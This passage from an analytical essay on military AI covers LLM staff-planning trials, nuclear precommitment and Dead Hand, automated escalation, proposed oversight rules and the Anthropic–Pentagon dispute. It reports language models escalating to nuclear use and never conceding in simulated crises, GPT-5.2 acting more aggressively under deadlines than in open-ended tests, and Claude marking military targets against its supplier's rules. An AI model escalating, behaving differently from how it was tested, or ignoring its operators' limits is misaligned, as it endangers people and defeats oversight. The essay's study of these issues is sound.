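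Bode's disagreement with Goldfarb and Lindsay affects how rules should be written. If prediction and judgement can be cleanly separated, a rule can leave prediction to machines and reserve judgement for people. Otherwise, the rule may reserve for people a choice that the software has already shaped. Bode has the better case for software that recommends actions, but Goldfarb and Lindsay's division works well enough for a program that only labels images.

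None of these scholars builds a theory on commitments. Goldfarb and Lindsay come closest when they discuss judgement that people specify in advance. The doctrine and standard procedures that Lindsay calls institutions contain many commitments, but he treats them as conditions that make automation possible, not as things to govern. Hunter and Bowen write about the logic of decisions, King about organisations and Bode about agency.

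### Staff experiments in 2025 and 2026

Most of these arguments predate AI agents built on language models. Armed forces have since tried these agents in staff work, usually without the controls a scientific experiment would need.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, a team planning for the Pacific used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, and when they later allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a plan. The plan did not account for limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw only after half an hour of play, and even then one member replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

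In the other exercise, army strategists on a basic course had to develop American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the software could not reason abductively, much as Hunter and Bowen would predict.

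The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The students also missed Taiwan, and that does not show that people lack abductive reasoning. The facilitator spotted the omission by comparing the class with earlier ones, which is itself reasoning from past cases. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a model several generations old. The planning game is more persuasive because it shows how people behaved when they had a plausible plan in front of them. A newer model might produce fewer flawed plans, but its users might also check them less.

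War on the Rocks reports that in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, one AI system drew up plans in less than a minute, and assessors rated 97% of them viable, meaning that they could work with the available fuel and forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were rated viable. The supplier had cleaned the data and translated the written material beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

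The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that in what appears to be the same trial, one of six systems beat the human participants. The people were deliberately put under stress, worked partly outside their specialisms, and had to absorb a 20-page briefing. One had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. UNIAN's figures differ. It reports that the AI was 97% *faster* and that 90% of its plans were acceptable. A system 97% faster than 19 minutes would take about 34 seconds, so both accounts agree on the speed, and one of them may have confused the percentages. Neither account names the underlying model.

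Even with these reservations, the result is evidence against the view that AI cannot help with planning. It fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument better. The task had clear limits and someone had prepared the data, which moved it from the corner of their table where people and machines work together towards the one where machines can work alone. But the assessors checked whether the aircraft had enough fuel and did not judge whether the attack was worth making, so a plan they found viable may still have been a bad idea.

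A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division trained language models on military doctrine and used them in an April 2026 field exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with mixed results. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said the models did not really understand three-dimensional space and were poor at developing tactical plans, according to 何 (2026), in *美陸軍測試 AI 戰術工具 大型語言模型難掌三維空間規劃*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Breaking Defense. Experienced staff had to do that work. But the brigade could send out a warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's order, and battalions finished their defence plans up to 72 hours early. AI also processed more than 25,000 reconnaissance reports in ten days.

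The brigade used the time it saved for war-gaming and rehearsals, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would hope. However, this is one commander's account, it does not name the models, and there is no second brigade for comparison. The weakness in spatial planning may be temporary, and it may not affect software built specifically for maps, which the system at Nellis could have been.

Other trials reveal less about judgement. The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix platform in a two-week wargame in March 2026 with more than 150 participants, as Jamison (2026) reports in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*. The platform speeds up analysis and records key decisions, but the report includes no comparison with a staff working without it. In July the Army tried COA-GPT, which it says could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI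 collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* gives no measurements, but it quotes the programme manager, who calls communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. His team lets soldiers draw on a shared map as well as type.

Some researchers have replaced all the human players in wargames with AI models. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes one such game, a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that these games can capture how strange people are, even if a model imitates their decisions well.

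### Judging well and answering for the judgement

When these scholars say that judgement must remain human, they may mean that AI cannot judge well or that someone who can be held accountable has to judge. Experiments can test only the claim about ability, and they could disprove it. In an article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay himself has asked when people will automate judgement and whether some parts of it will resist automation.

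A program could automate part of this judgement by predicting it. If it had seen a commander weigh civilian harm against military advantage in 500 cases, it might forecast how she would weigh the next one. That part of judgement would then be as easy to automate as other predictions, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgement would shift. The forecast would be least reliable in a case unlike the earlier 500, where even the commander might not know in advance what she would decide.

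Even if a program performs well, that does not show it should make the final decision. Erskine and Miller, who write about decisions to go to war, say that language models only imitate deliberation, and that leaders who believe otherwise may hand over responsibility along with the decision. Their warning about leaders does not depend on their claim about models. If a future model really did deliberate, a president who started a war on its advice would still owe the public an explanation.

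No test result could refute the demand for an answerable person, so none can support it either. The demand rests on moral and legal reasons, such as the victims' claim to an explanation and the need for someone whom a court or parliament can question. Having an answerable person does not guarantee good decisions. The crew of the Vincennes were answerable, and they overrode a computer that was right. If software proves better than officers at some task, an officer who ignores it may have to justify that choice too.

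The demand for human judgement does not settle how often a person must step in. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to take responsibility for the plans they present, and to stop using the software whenever they no longer understand the plan. An officer could meet that standard by checking every step or by setting limits beforehand and reviewing the result. Evidence of how well the software performs helps in choosing between the two. A commander whose software has planned fuel and routes reliably can let it continue within fixed limits. If the same software suggests how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in destroying a bridge, the commander may consider the suggestion but cannot defend the attack by pointing to it.

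## Commitments that cannot be withdrawn in time

In the drone example, the commander lost the power to recall the drones because the enemy jammed the link. Governments sometimes give up this kind of power on purpose. A precommitment is a commitment deliberately made hard to revoke, usually so that others will believe it. It matters most in nuclear deterrence, where a country that carries out its threat may be destroyed in return.

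### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such commitments in the 1960s. Suppose a nuclear power threatens a nuclear strike if a nuclear-armed rival invades its ally. Once the invasion has happened, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the rival may not believe it. For this reason, Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". The threat becomes believable if the country that made it can no longer back down.

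Schelling illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. This fails if the other driver doesn't see it, and both may die if they try it at the same time.

Schelling called a weaker version of this the "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. Governments do something similar when they put nuclear forces on high alert or let junior officers launch weapons. Even then, barring an accident, a person has to decide to fire. An automated launch system would remove more of that choice, though people would still have to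 build it and switch it on.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semi-autonomous. Once someone turned it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

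Other accounts describe a more automatic system that can send a prepared launch order directly to command posts and missile silos. The accounts differ on whether someone in the bunker could refuse to launch. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the design, and the system may have changed since the 1980s.

Either way, Perimeter required explosions on the ground before it would act. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had misread sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov's decision is a good argument against any system that launches on a warning alone, but the false alarm should not have triggered Perimeter, because there were no explosions.

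Perimeter is also an odd example of precommitment, because Moscow kept it secret and the Western public learned of it only after the Cold War. Even if a secret system guarantees retaliation, it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. It might have made Soviet leaders more patient, since they had less reason to launch quickly on a doubtful warning if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths.

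### British voters and MPs on automated threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint. British respondents first read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but had not explicitly threatened nuclear use. Respondents then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Either Putin would make the final decision, or an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders.

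In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, respondents thought nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points more likely if the threat was automated, and an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% when he kept the decision. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.

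The third survey, in October 2024, covered 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read all three versions:

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

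The MPs found the automated threat hardly more credible than the one Putin controlled, and the small difference could easily be chance. They were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on the scale (p ≈ 0.04), but that result comes from a one-sided test and would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Even with an automated threat, the average MP leaned towards crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat. The study did not test either explanation.

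MPs are closer to such decisions than voters are, so their answers are better evidence of what automation would achieve, and they suggest it would achieve little. The scenario also made the threat unusually convincing, because intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, NATO would have to consider whether someone in Moscow could still turn it off. An article on the study in War on the Rocks warns that states may be tempted to automate launches to coerce others. They could be tempted even if automation doesn't work, as long as their leaders believe it does.

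### Committing to a signal

A government can also bind itself without giving up the choice between war and peace. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, model a defender that holds something, such as a territory, and a challenger that wants it. A resolute defender would fight for the territory and an irresolute one would give it up, but the challenger can't tell which kind it faces. The defender can send a costly signal, such as a military exercise. The game has four steps:

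1. Before it knows how much the territory will matter to it, the defender publicly commits to a rule that assigns a signal to each level of resolve.
2. It learns its resolve and sends the signal that the rule requires.
3. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
4. If there is an attack, the defender is free to fight or give way.

Without the rule, a resolute defender has to spend enough on its signal that an irresolute one would not copy it. Suppose an irresolute defender values the territory at 80 and would certainly be attacked if the challenger knew it was irresolute. If looking resolute gave it a 40% chance of avoiding the attack, copying the signal would be worth 32 to it, so a resolute defender would have to spend 32 to deter copying.

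A binding rule prevents an irresolute defender from copying a resolute defender's signal, so the signal only has to be visible and might cost 1. If the defender is more likely to be resolute than not, the rule should make the *irresolute* defender send the signal instead, so that doing nothing indicates resolve. With an 80% chance that the defender is resolute, this reduces the average cost from 0.8 to 0.2.

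The usual alternative is for leaders to stake their reputation on a threat, so that voters punish them if they back down. If leaders can make that punishment severe enough, this serves the defender better than the signalling rule. But it can also cause more wars, because some challengers attack anyway and even an irresolute government then has to fight. If leaders can make the punishment only mild, irresolute governments bluff and challengers test them. In that case the signalling rule serves the defender better and leads to fewer wars.

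Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or algorithms could make the rule binding. An algorithm could, for example, fire off ammunition without hurting anyone. This leaves the decision to fight with people, so it is much safer than automatic retaliation. But such an algorithm is hard to build because it would have to measure how much a government cares about a territory, and rivals would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the result. Sawada and colleagues also assume that challengers never misread a signal, and they leave human intervention in the algorithm to future research.

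### The cost of a false trigger

With automatic retaliation, a government trades a lower risk of attack for a risk that the system fires by mistake. Some invented numbers show how the two compare. Without automation, there is a 10% chance of an attack that costs the defender 5, so its expected loss is 0.5. With automatic retaliation, the chance of attack falls to 1%, but an attack now leads to a war that costs 10, for an expected loss of 0.1. If *p* is the chance of a false trigger, which starts the same war, the total is 0.1 + 10*p*. The two policies are equal when

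0.1 + 10*p* = 0.5, which gives *p* = 4%.

Automation is the better policy only if the probability of a false trigger is below *p* = 0.5/*W* − 0.01, where *W* is the loss from war. This threshold falls as the war gets worse, from 1.5% at a loss of 20 to 0.25% at 40. At 50 it reaches zero, so automation would bring no gain even if the system never triggered falsely.

A worse war might also frighten off more attackers, but the chance of attack can fall only from 1% to zero. Even with perfect deterrence, a war that did 500 units of harm would require a false-trigger risk below 0.1%. Engineers could hardly show that a system was that reliable, because they cannot test it in a real nuclear war.

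Suppose the government now lets an officer cancel the retaliation, and the officer catches nine out of ten false triggers. Potential attackers suspect that the officer might also hesitate after a real attack, so the chance of attack rises from 1% to 3%. If every real attack still leads to war, the expected loss is 0.3 + *p*:

| Chance of a false trigger | No automation | Automatic retaliation | Automatic, with an officer who can cancel |
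|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.40 |

If the chance of a false trigger is above about 2.2%, the officer prevents more harm than the lost credibility causes. But if attackers' doubts raised the chance of attack to 5%, the expected loss would be at least 0.5, and the government might as well not automate.

The officer also needs time and independent information to catch errors, and the Patriot crew in Iraq had only about a minute. A government could allow cancellation only for technical faults, which should weaken its credibility less. But its enemies could not check that the officer would obey that limit after a real attack.

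### When two sets of orders meet

If both sides automate their responses, they can escalate even when each system works as programmed and each rule sounds defensible on its own. For example, a faulty drone from country A might stray across a disputed sea border. Country B's system is programmed to jam intruders, so it jams the drone. A's system is programmed to treat jamming as hostile and destroy the jammer, so it does. B's system is programmed to strike any base that fires on its equipment, so it bombs A's base.

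Rules that forbid escalation can fail too. Suppose each side orders its system only to match the other's last move, but the sensors on both sides overestimate that move by 20%. The tenth reply is then about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as strong as the first move. Diplomats have ten days to notice if each reply takes a day, but only five minutes if each takes 30 seconds.

Something similar happened in finance in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Share prices recovered, and exchanges have since added more automatic pauses in trading. Nobody can stop two hostile armies at once the way an exchange can stop all its traders.

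One side can still stop the escalation alone. If B's system in the matching example stopped after the third reply and asked an officer what to do, the response would have grown only to about 1.7 times the first move, and A's system would have nothing further to match. But it is hard to know beforehand that such a pause is needed. B's testers can examine their own rules in detail and find nothing wrong, because the danger comes partly from A's rules, which are probably secret.

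### Language models in simulated crises

A language model chooses each response afresh, so its developers can't simply read its rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three such models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both players forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

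In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Credible threats did not reliably deter nuclear use. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing.

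GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games, mostly because it held back while they escalated, but it won six of the eight games with deadlines. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its restraint. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the other details of those scenarios.

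Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes raising a player's action by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into full war. (According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose full war, which contradicts the main text.) Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, and 86% of the games had at least one accident.

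Payne calls it "somewhat alarming" that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. But the scoring discouraged concessions. The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually meant losing territory. The study had no human players for comparison, but people have also used nuclear weapons in wargames. In an earlier game with officers, officials and academics, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, some groups had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command. Between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack in one scenario.

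Payne mentions two 2024 studies of older models. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive.

Simulations like these are useful for finding faults, such as GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines, that an army would want to know about before it used a model as an adviser. They can't show how likely a real nuclear war is, because the players risk nothing, the designers decide what counts as winning, and developers have since released newer models. In a real crisis, a model would more likely advise a leader than replace one, and these games don't show how much of its advice a frightened president would follow.

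### Who gave up the power to stop

If Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter correctly, it would have met a rule that a human must launch the weapons. But the rule would have done little about the main danger, which was that the official in the bunker would have had no contact with anyone who could change the orders and little evidence beyond sensor data. Britain has a comparable arrangement without AI. Its prime ministers write "letters of last resort", sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if an attack destroys the government, by which time nobody is left to withdraw them.

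The commitment view therefore explains the danger of automatic retaliation better. A machine carries out the retaliation, but people chose to give up the ability to call it off so that their enemies would believe the threat. The decision view is still right that machines make a difference, because an officer may refuse to launch, while software fires whenever its conditions are met. Requiring a human decision would also rule out full automation, whichever view explains the danger better.

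Payne's games fit the decision view better. The models could change course every turn, so nobody had given up the power to revoke a commitment, yet no model ever made a concession. If an army let such a model manage a crisis, a right to reconsider would be of little use unless a person exercised it. The sea-border example is harder to assign to either view. Machines carried out every step, and each government had approved its own rules, but neither had approved the sequence that the two sets of rules produced together.

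Deterrence is also awkward for supporters of the commitment view, who want people to be able to revoke any commitment to use force. A precommitment is useful to a government because people can't easily revoke it. Supporters could accept an exception for nuclear retaliation. Otherwise they have to argue that the extra deterrence is not worth the risk of a false trigger. That argument is stronger the worse the war would be.

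## Rules that each view would write

Supporters of either view could turn it into law. A simple law based on the decision view would ban weapons that target people and require a human to approve each attack by any other weapon. Some of the view's supporters, including the ICRC, would accept less than human approval of every attack.

Nobody seems to have drafted a matching law for the commitment view, but its concerns translate into five duties for armed forces:

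1. Write down the limits of a use of force before it starts, including the targets, the area and the evidence required.
2. Name the official who answers for those limits.
3. Set a time at which the permission expires unless someone renews it.
4. Name the people who can revoke the permission, and make sure they can do so in time.
5. Record every later change, including changes to software, and who approved it.

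These duties would also apply to target lists and to software that only makes recommendations.

### Five seconds to decide

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed an unusually specific rule that fits the decision view. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement if a mission required it, but Congress would have to be told. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

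The group says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. Drivers see traffic every day, so a target in an unfamiliar town is probably harder to judge. An officer who spent five seconds on each target could also lawfully approve 1,000 of them in about 83 minutes. The group concedes that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

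Its main historical example is the Patriot missile system. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically attacked and hit another friendly aircraft. The human step did not prevent this because the officer either did not know or did not remember what it would set off. The five-second rule would probably not have applied to either incident, because Patriot would fall under the exemption for urgent defence.

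Under the group's other proposal, a supplier would have to document its system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses before winning a contract. The group cites Maven, whose image recognition was trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, until developers added satellite images from there. A buyer could have discovered that problem by reading an honest list of the training data, while a reviewer with five seconds would have had little chance of doing so.

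### Building human choices into the software

Several proposals would move most of the human choice to a point well before the attack. Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, call theirs synthesized command. The original version, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), divides oversight among three groups. System architects write the basic logic, commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in contact with the system and can override or halt it. Software that merges intelligence gets more latitude, but a human must evaluate and approve targets and attacks. The system also keeps a continuous archive of its actions and its operators' instructions. Annett and Giordano accept that approval causes delay, but argue that the delay allows better judgement.

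*Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 Breaking Defense article, is much less favourable to requiring human approval. It argues that software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time it asks an officer about a strike, which leaves the officer few real options. Asking for approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. The article instead proposes translating the commander's intent into constraints and numerical weights that guide the software throughout.

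They sort a system's behaviour by how often it changes. Slow components include the commander's intent and government policy, while fast ones include reactions to local conditions. Let *A*(*f*) be the strength of the system's behaviour at frequency *f*, and *W*(*f*) the weight that people give it. On the simplest reading, the resulting behaviour is

*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

A weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 reduces it to a fifth. That makes sense for actions that can be larger or smaller, such as a change of course. But a drone either fires a missile or doesn't, so someone would still have to decide at what value it fires, and the article does not explain how to choose that value. It also defines *S*(*f*) inconsistently, as the system's actual behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in a caption. It doesn't specify who may change the weights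 during a mission, or whether a human must still approve attacks, as in the 2025 version. Annett and Giordano report no tests.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, makes a clearer case for control at the design stage in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives. Any rule for attacking vans will miss some bombs and hit some harmless vehicles, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. The table shows invented results for 1,000 vans, ten of which carry bombs:

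| Setting of the software | Vans with bombs that it attacks | Harmless vans that it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 of 10 | 5 of 990 |
| Aggressive | 9 of 10 | 50 of 990 |

The aggressive setting stops three more bombs and hits 45 more harmless vans. Santoro argues that doctrine and rules of engagement should determine this balance beforehand, because tired and frightened soldiers would each set it differently. Operators would no longer overrule individual attacks, but would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift from its expected pattern of attacks.

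He is right that a soldier at a roadblock should not have to decide for himself how to weigh missed bombs against dead civilians. But the law also requires a judgement about each attack, and attacking a van beside a market is different from attacking the same van on an empty road. Watching for patterns works best when there are many attacks to compare. Suppose the brigade's drones make ten attacks and misidentify 20% of their targets when testers had expected 5%. The monitors would see an average of two errors instead of the expected 0.5, and only if they could tell which attacks were errors. Two errors in ten attacks would be weak evidence that the error rate was higher than expected, and people would already have died by the time the monitors had that evidence.

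Santoro's criticism of late override also covers only operators who are under extreme time pressure and have no more information than the system. A forward observer who can see refugees has more information than the drone, and staff who plan a strike days ahead aren't under that pressure. On accountability, he would extend the military's existing distinctions between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to engineers, buyers and senior leaders. He doesn't specify which official should be responsible for the chosen balance, how long it stays valid or who can suspend it.

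### Responsibility over a system's whole life

Armed forces also make choices after a system is designed and before it is used in an attack, when they test it, train its users, deploy it somewhere new or update it. The most prominent proposal that covers all these stages is *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. Kenneth Payne and Michael Horowitz were among the commissioners, and Ingvild Bode, Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey advised the commission.

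The commission uses "responsibility by design" to mean that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start and maintain it until the system is retired. It wants states to adopt national policies for this that include rigorous testing, training for the people involved and "key intervention points" that each state identifies. It also recommends a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to help states with less experience.

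Bode's work suggests why a single checkpoint may not be enough. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, she and Tom Watts found that decades of automation in air-defence systems had gradually made a smaller human role seem normal. If no single decision removed human control, a review of any one system might find nothing wrong. Reviewers who take a life-cycle approach can compare what people can do under a new system with what they could do under the old one.

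The commission's wording is weakest where it assigns responsibility. One principle is that engineers must build AI systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". But an operator does not choose the training data or the balance between missed bombs and dead civilians. Read literally, the principle could leave the operator blamed for other people's choices, the "moral crumple zone" that Bode warns about. The commission's recommendation on nuclear weapons is also inconsistent. In the heading, the commission asks states to agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to use these weapons stays under human control, but in the explanation it would accept national policy declarations, which a later government can usually withdraw.

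### When a supplier sets the limits

Companies that supply AI models to armed forces set limits on what the models may do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* treats this as a threat to the state's authority. It defines decision sovereignty as control over which outputs may inform which actions, how the system divides tasks among models, which version of a model runs, what the software refuses to do, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval.

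A supplier can weaken this control without meaning any harm. It may build its own restrictions into the model, release an update that changes the model's recommendations, or withdraw access. It may also hold the only information that would explain a refusal. Staff may get so used to a product that they stop asking for anything it doesn't do. The paper proposes putting a layer of state-owned software between the model and any action. That layer would hold the rules and the records, and let the army return to an earlier version of a model or switch to another company's.

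This would make record-keeping and revocation much easier. But the paper reports no experiment and leaves out the design's inner workings as trade secrets, so outsiders can't test whether the layer would work. A replacement model that connects to the same software would also need testing before it is used in war, because it will make different mistakes.

The paper's main example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic later asked the Pentagon to accept two exceptions to its use of Claude: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

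On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, in which he stressed that defence and intelligence agencies already used Claude extensively. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence and did not object to them on principle, but he considered current models too unreliable to power them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Defence Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label usually given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

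Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts reached different results. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation on 27 August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere but may not punish the supplier for refusing its demands.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges considered it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority held that this law, unlike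 the one in the California case, does not require a hostile motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a supply chain risk designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later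 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) carries his remarks and cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case.

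Much of the Pentagon's stated worry is that a supplier could stop its model from working in the middle of an operation, a power that no commander gave it. The five duties could reduce that risk. A contract could set the supplier's limits before the work starts, require notice of any change, and let the Pentagon keep using an approved version until an operation ends.

No such procedure would settle who should set the limits. A state with full decision sovereignty could delete a ban on autonomous weapons whenever it liked. That power is reasonable for an elected government, which answers to voters and courts in a way that a company does not, but the public would lose an outside check on the government.

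Other suppliers have accepted looser or differently worded limits. Google's agreement allows any lawful use but excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) cites the BBC for these terms. OpenAI's contracts exclude directing autonomous weapons and making "high-stakes automated decisions", according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Neither company's limits clearly rule out a strike that software proposes and an officer approves, because a human formally makes the decision.

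A supplier's model also may not follow the supplier's rules. Anthropic's rules of October 2026 forbid using Claude to build targeting software, but outside testers found that its models readily marked military targets in images, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

### Two attacks under both sets of rules

The case of the brigade's drones and the civilian convoy tests the rules on autonomous weapons. To test the rules on strikes that software proposes, suppose a program recommends bombing a warehouse that the target database lists as an arms depot. An officer reads the file for seven minutes and approves the strike. The file is three years old, and an aid organisation has rented the building for the past year.

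The table adds some variations, including drones with orders to hunt soldiers:

| What goes wrong | Ban on weapons that target people | Human approval of each attack | The five commitment duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone mistakes a combine harvester for a gun | No effect | Prevents the attack if the operator can see the mistake in the image | No effect if the harvester is inside the permitted area and meets the evidence standard |
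| The convoy arrives while the radio link works | No effect | Helps if someone has told the operator about the convoy | Help if the observer can reach someone with the power to recall the drones |
| The convoy arrives during jamming | No effect | Prevents any attack, because nobody can approve it | Prevent an attack only if the permission has expired or the order tells the drones to stop |
| The officer approves the warehouse strike from an old file | No effect | No effect, because the officer did approve it | Prevent the strike if the entry had expired and renewal required new evidence |
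| The aid organisation moved in last week, after someone renewed the entry | No effect | Prevents the strike if the officer sees a current image | No effect unless someone revokes the entry |
| A drone hunting soldiers attacks one who is surrendering | Prevents the attack | Prevents it if the operator notices the surrender in time | No effect if the order permits attacks on soldiers and has no term for surrender |

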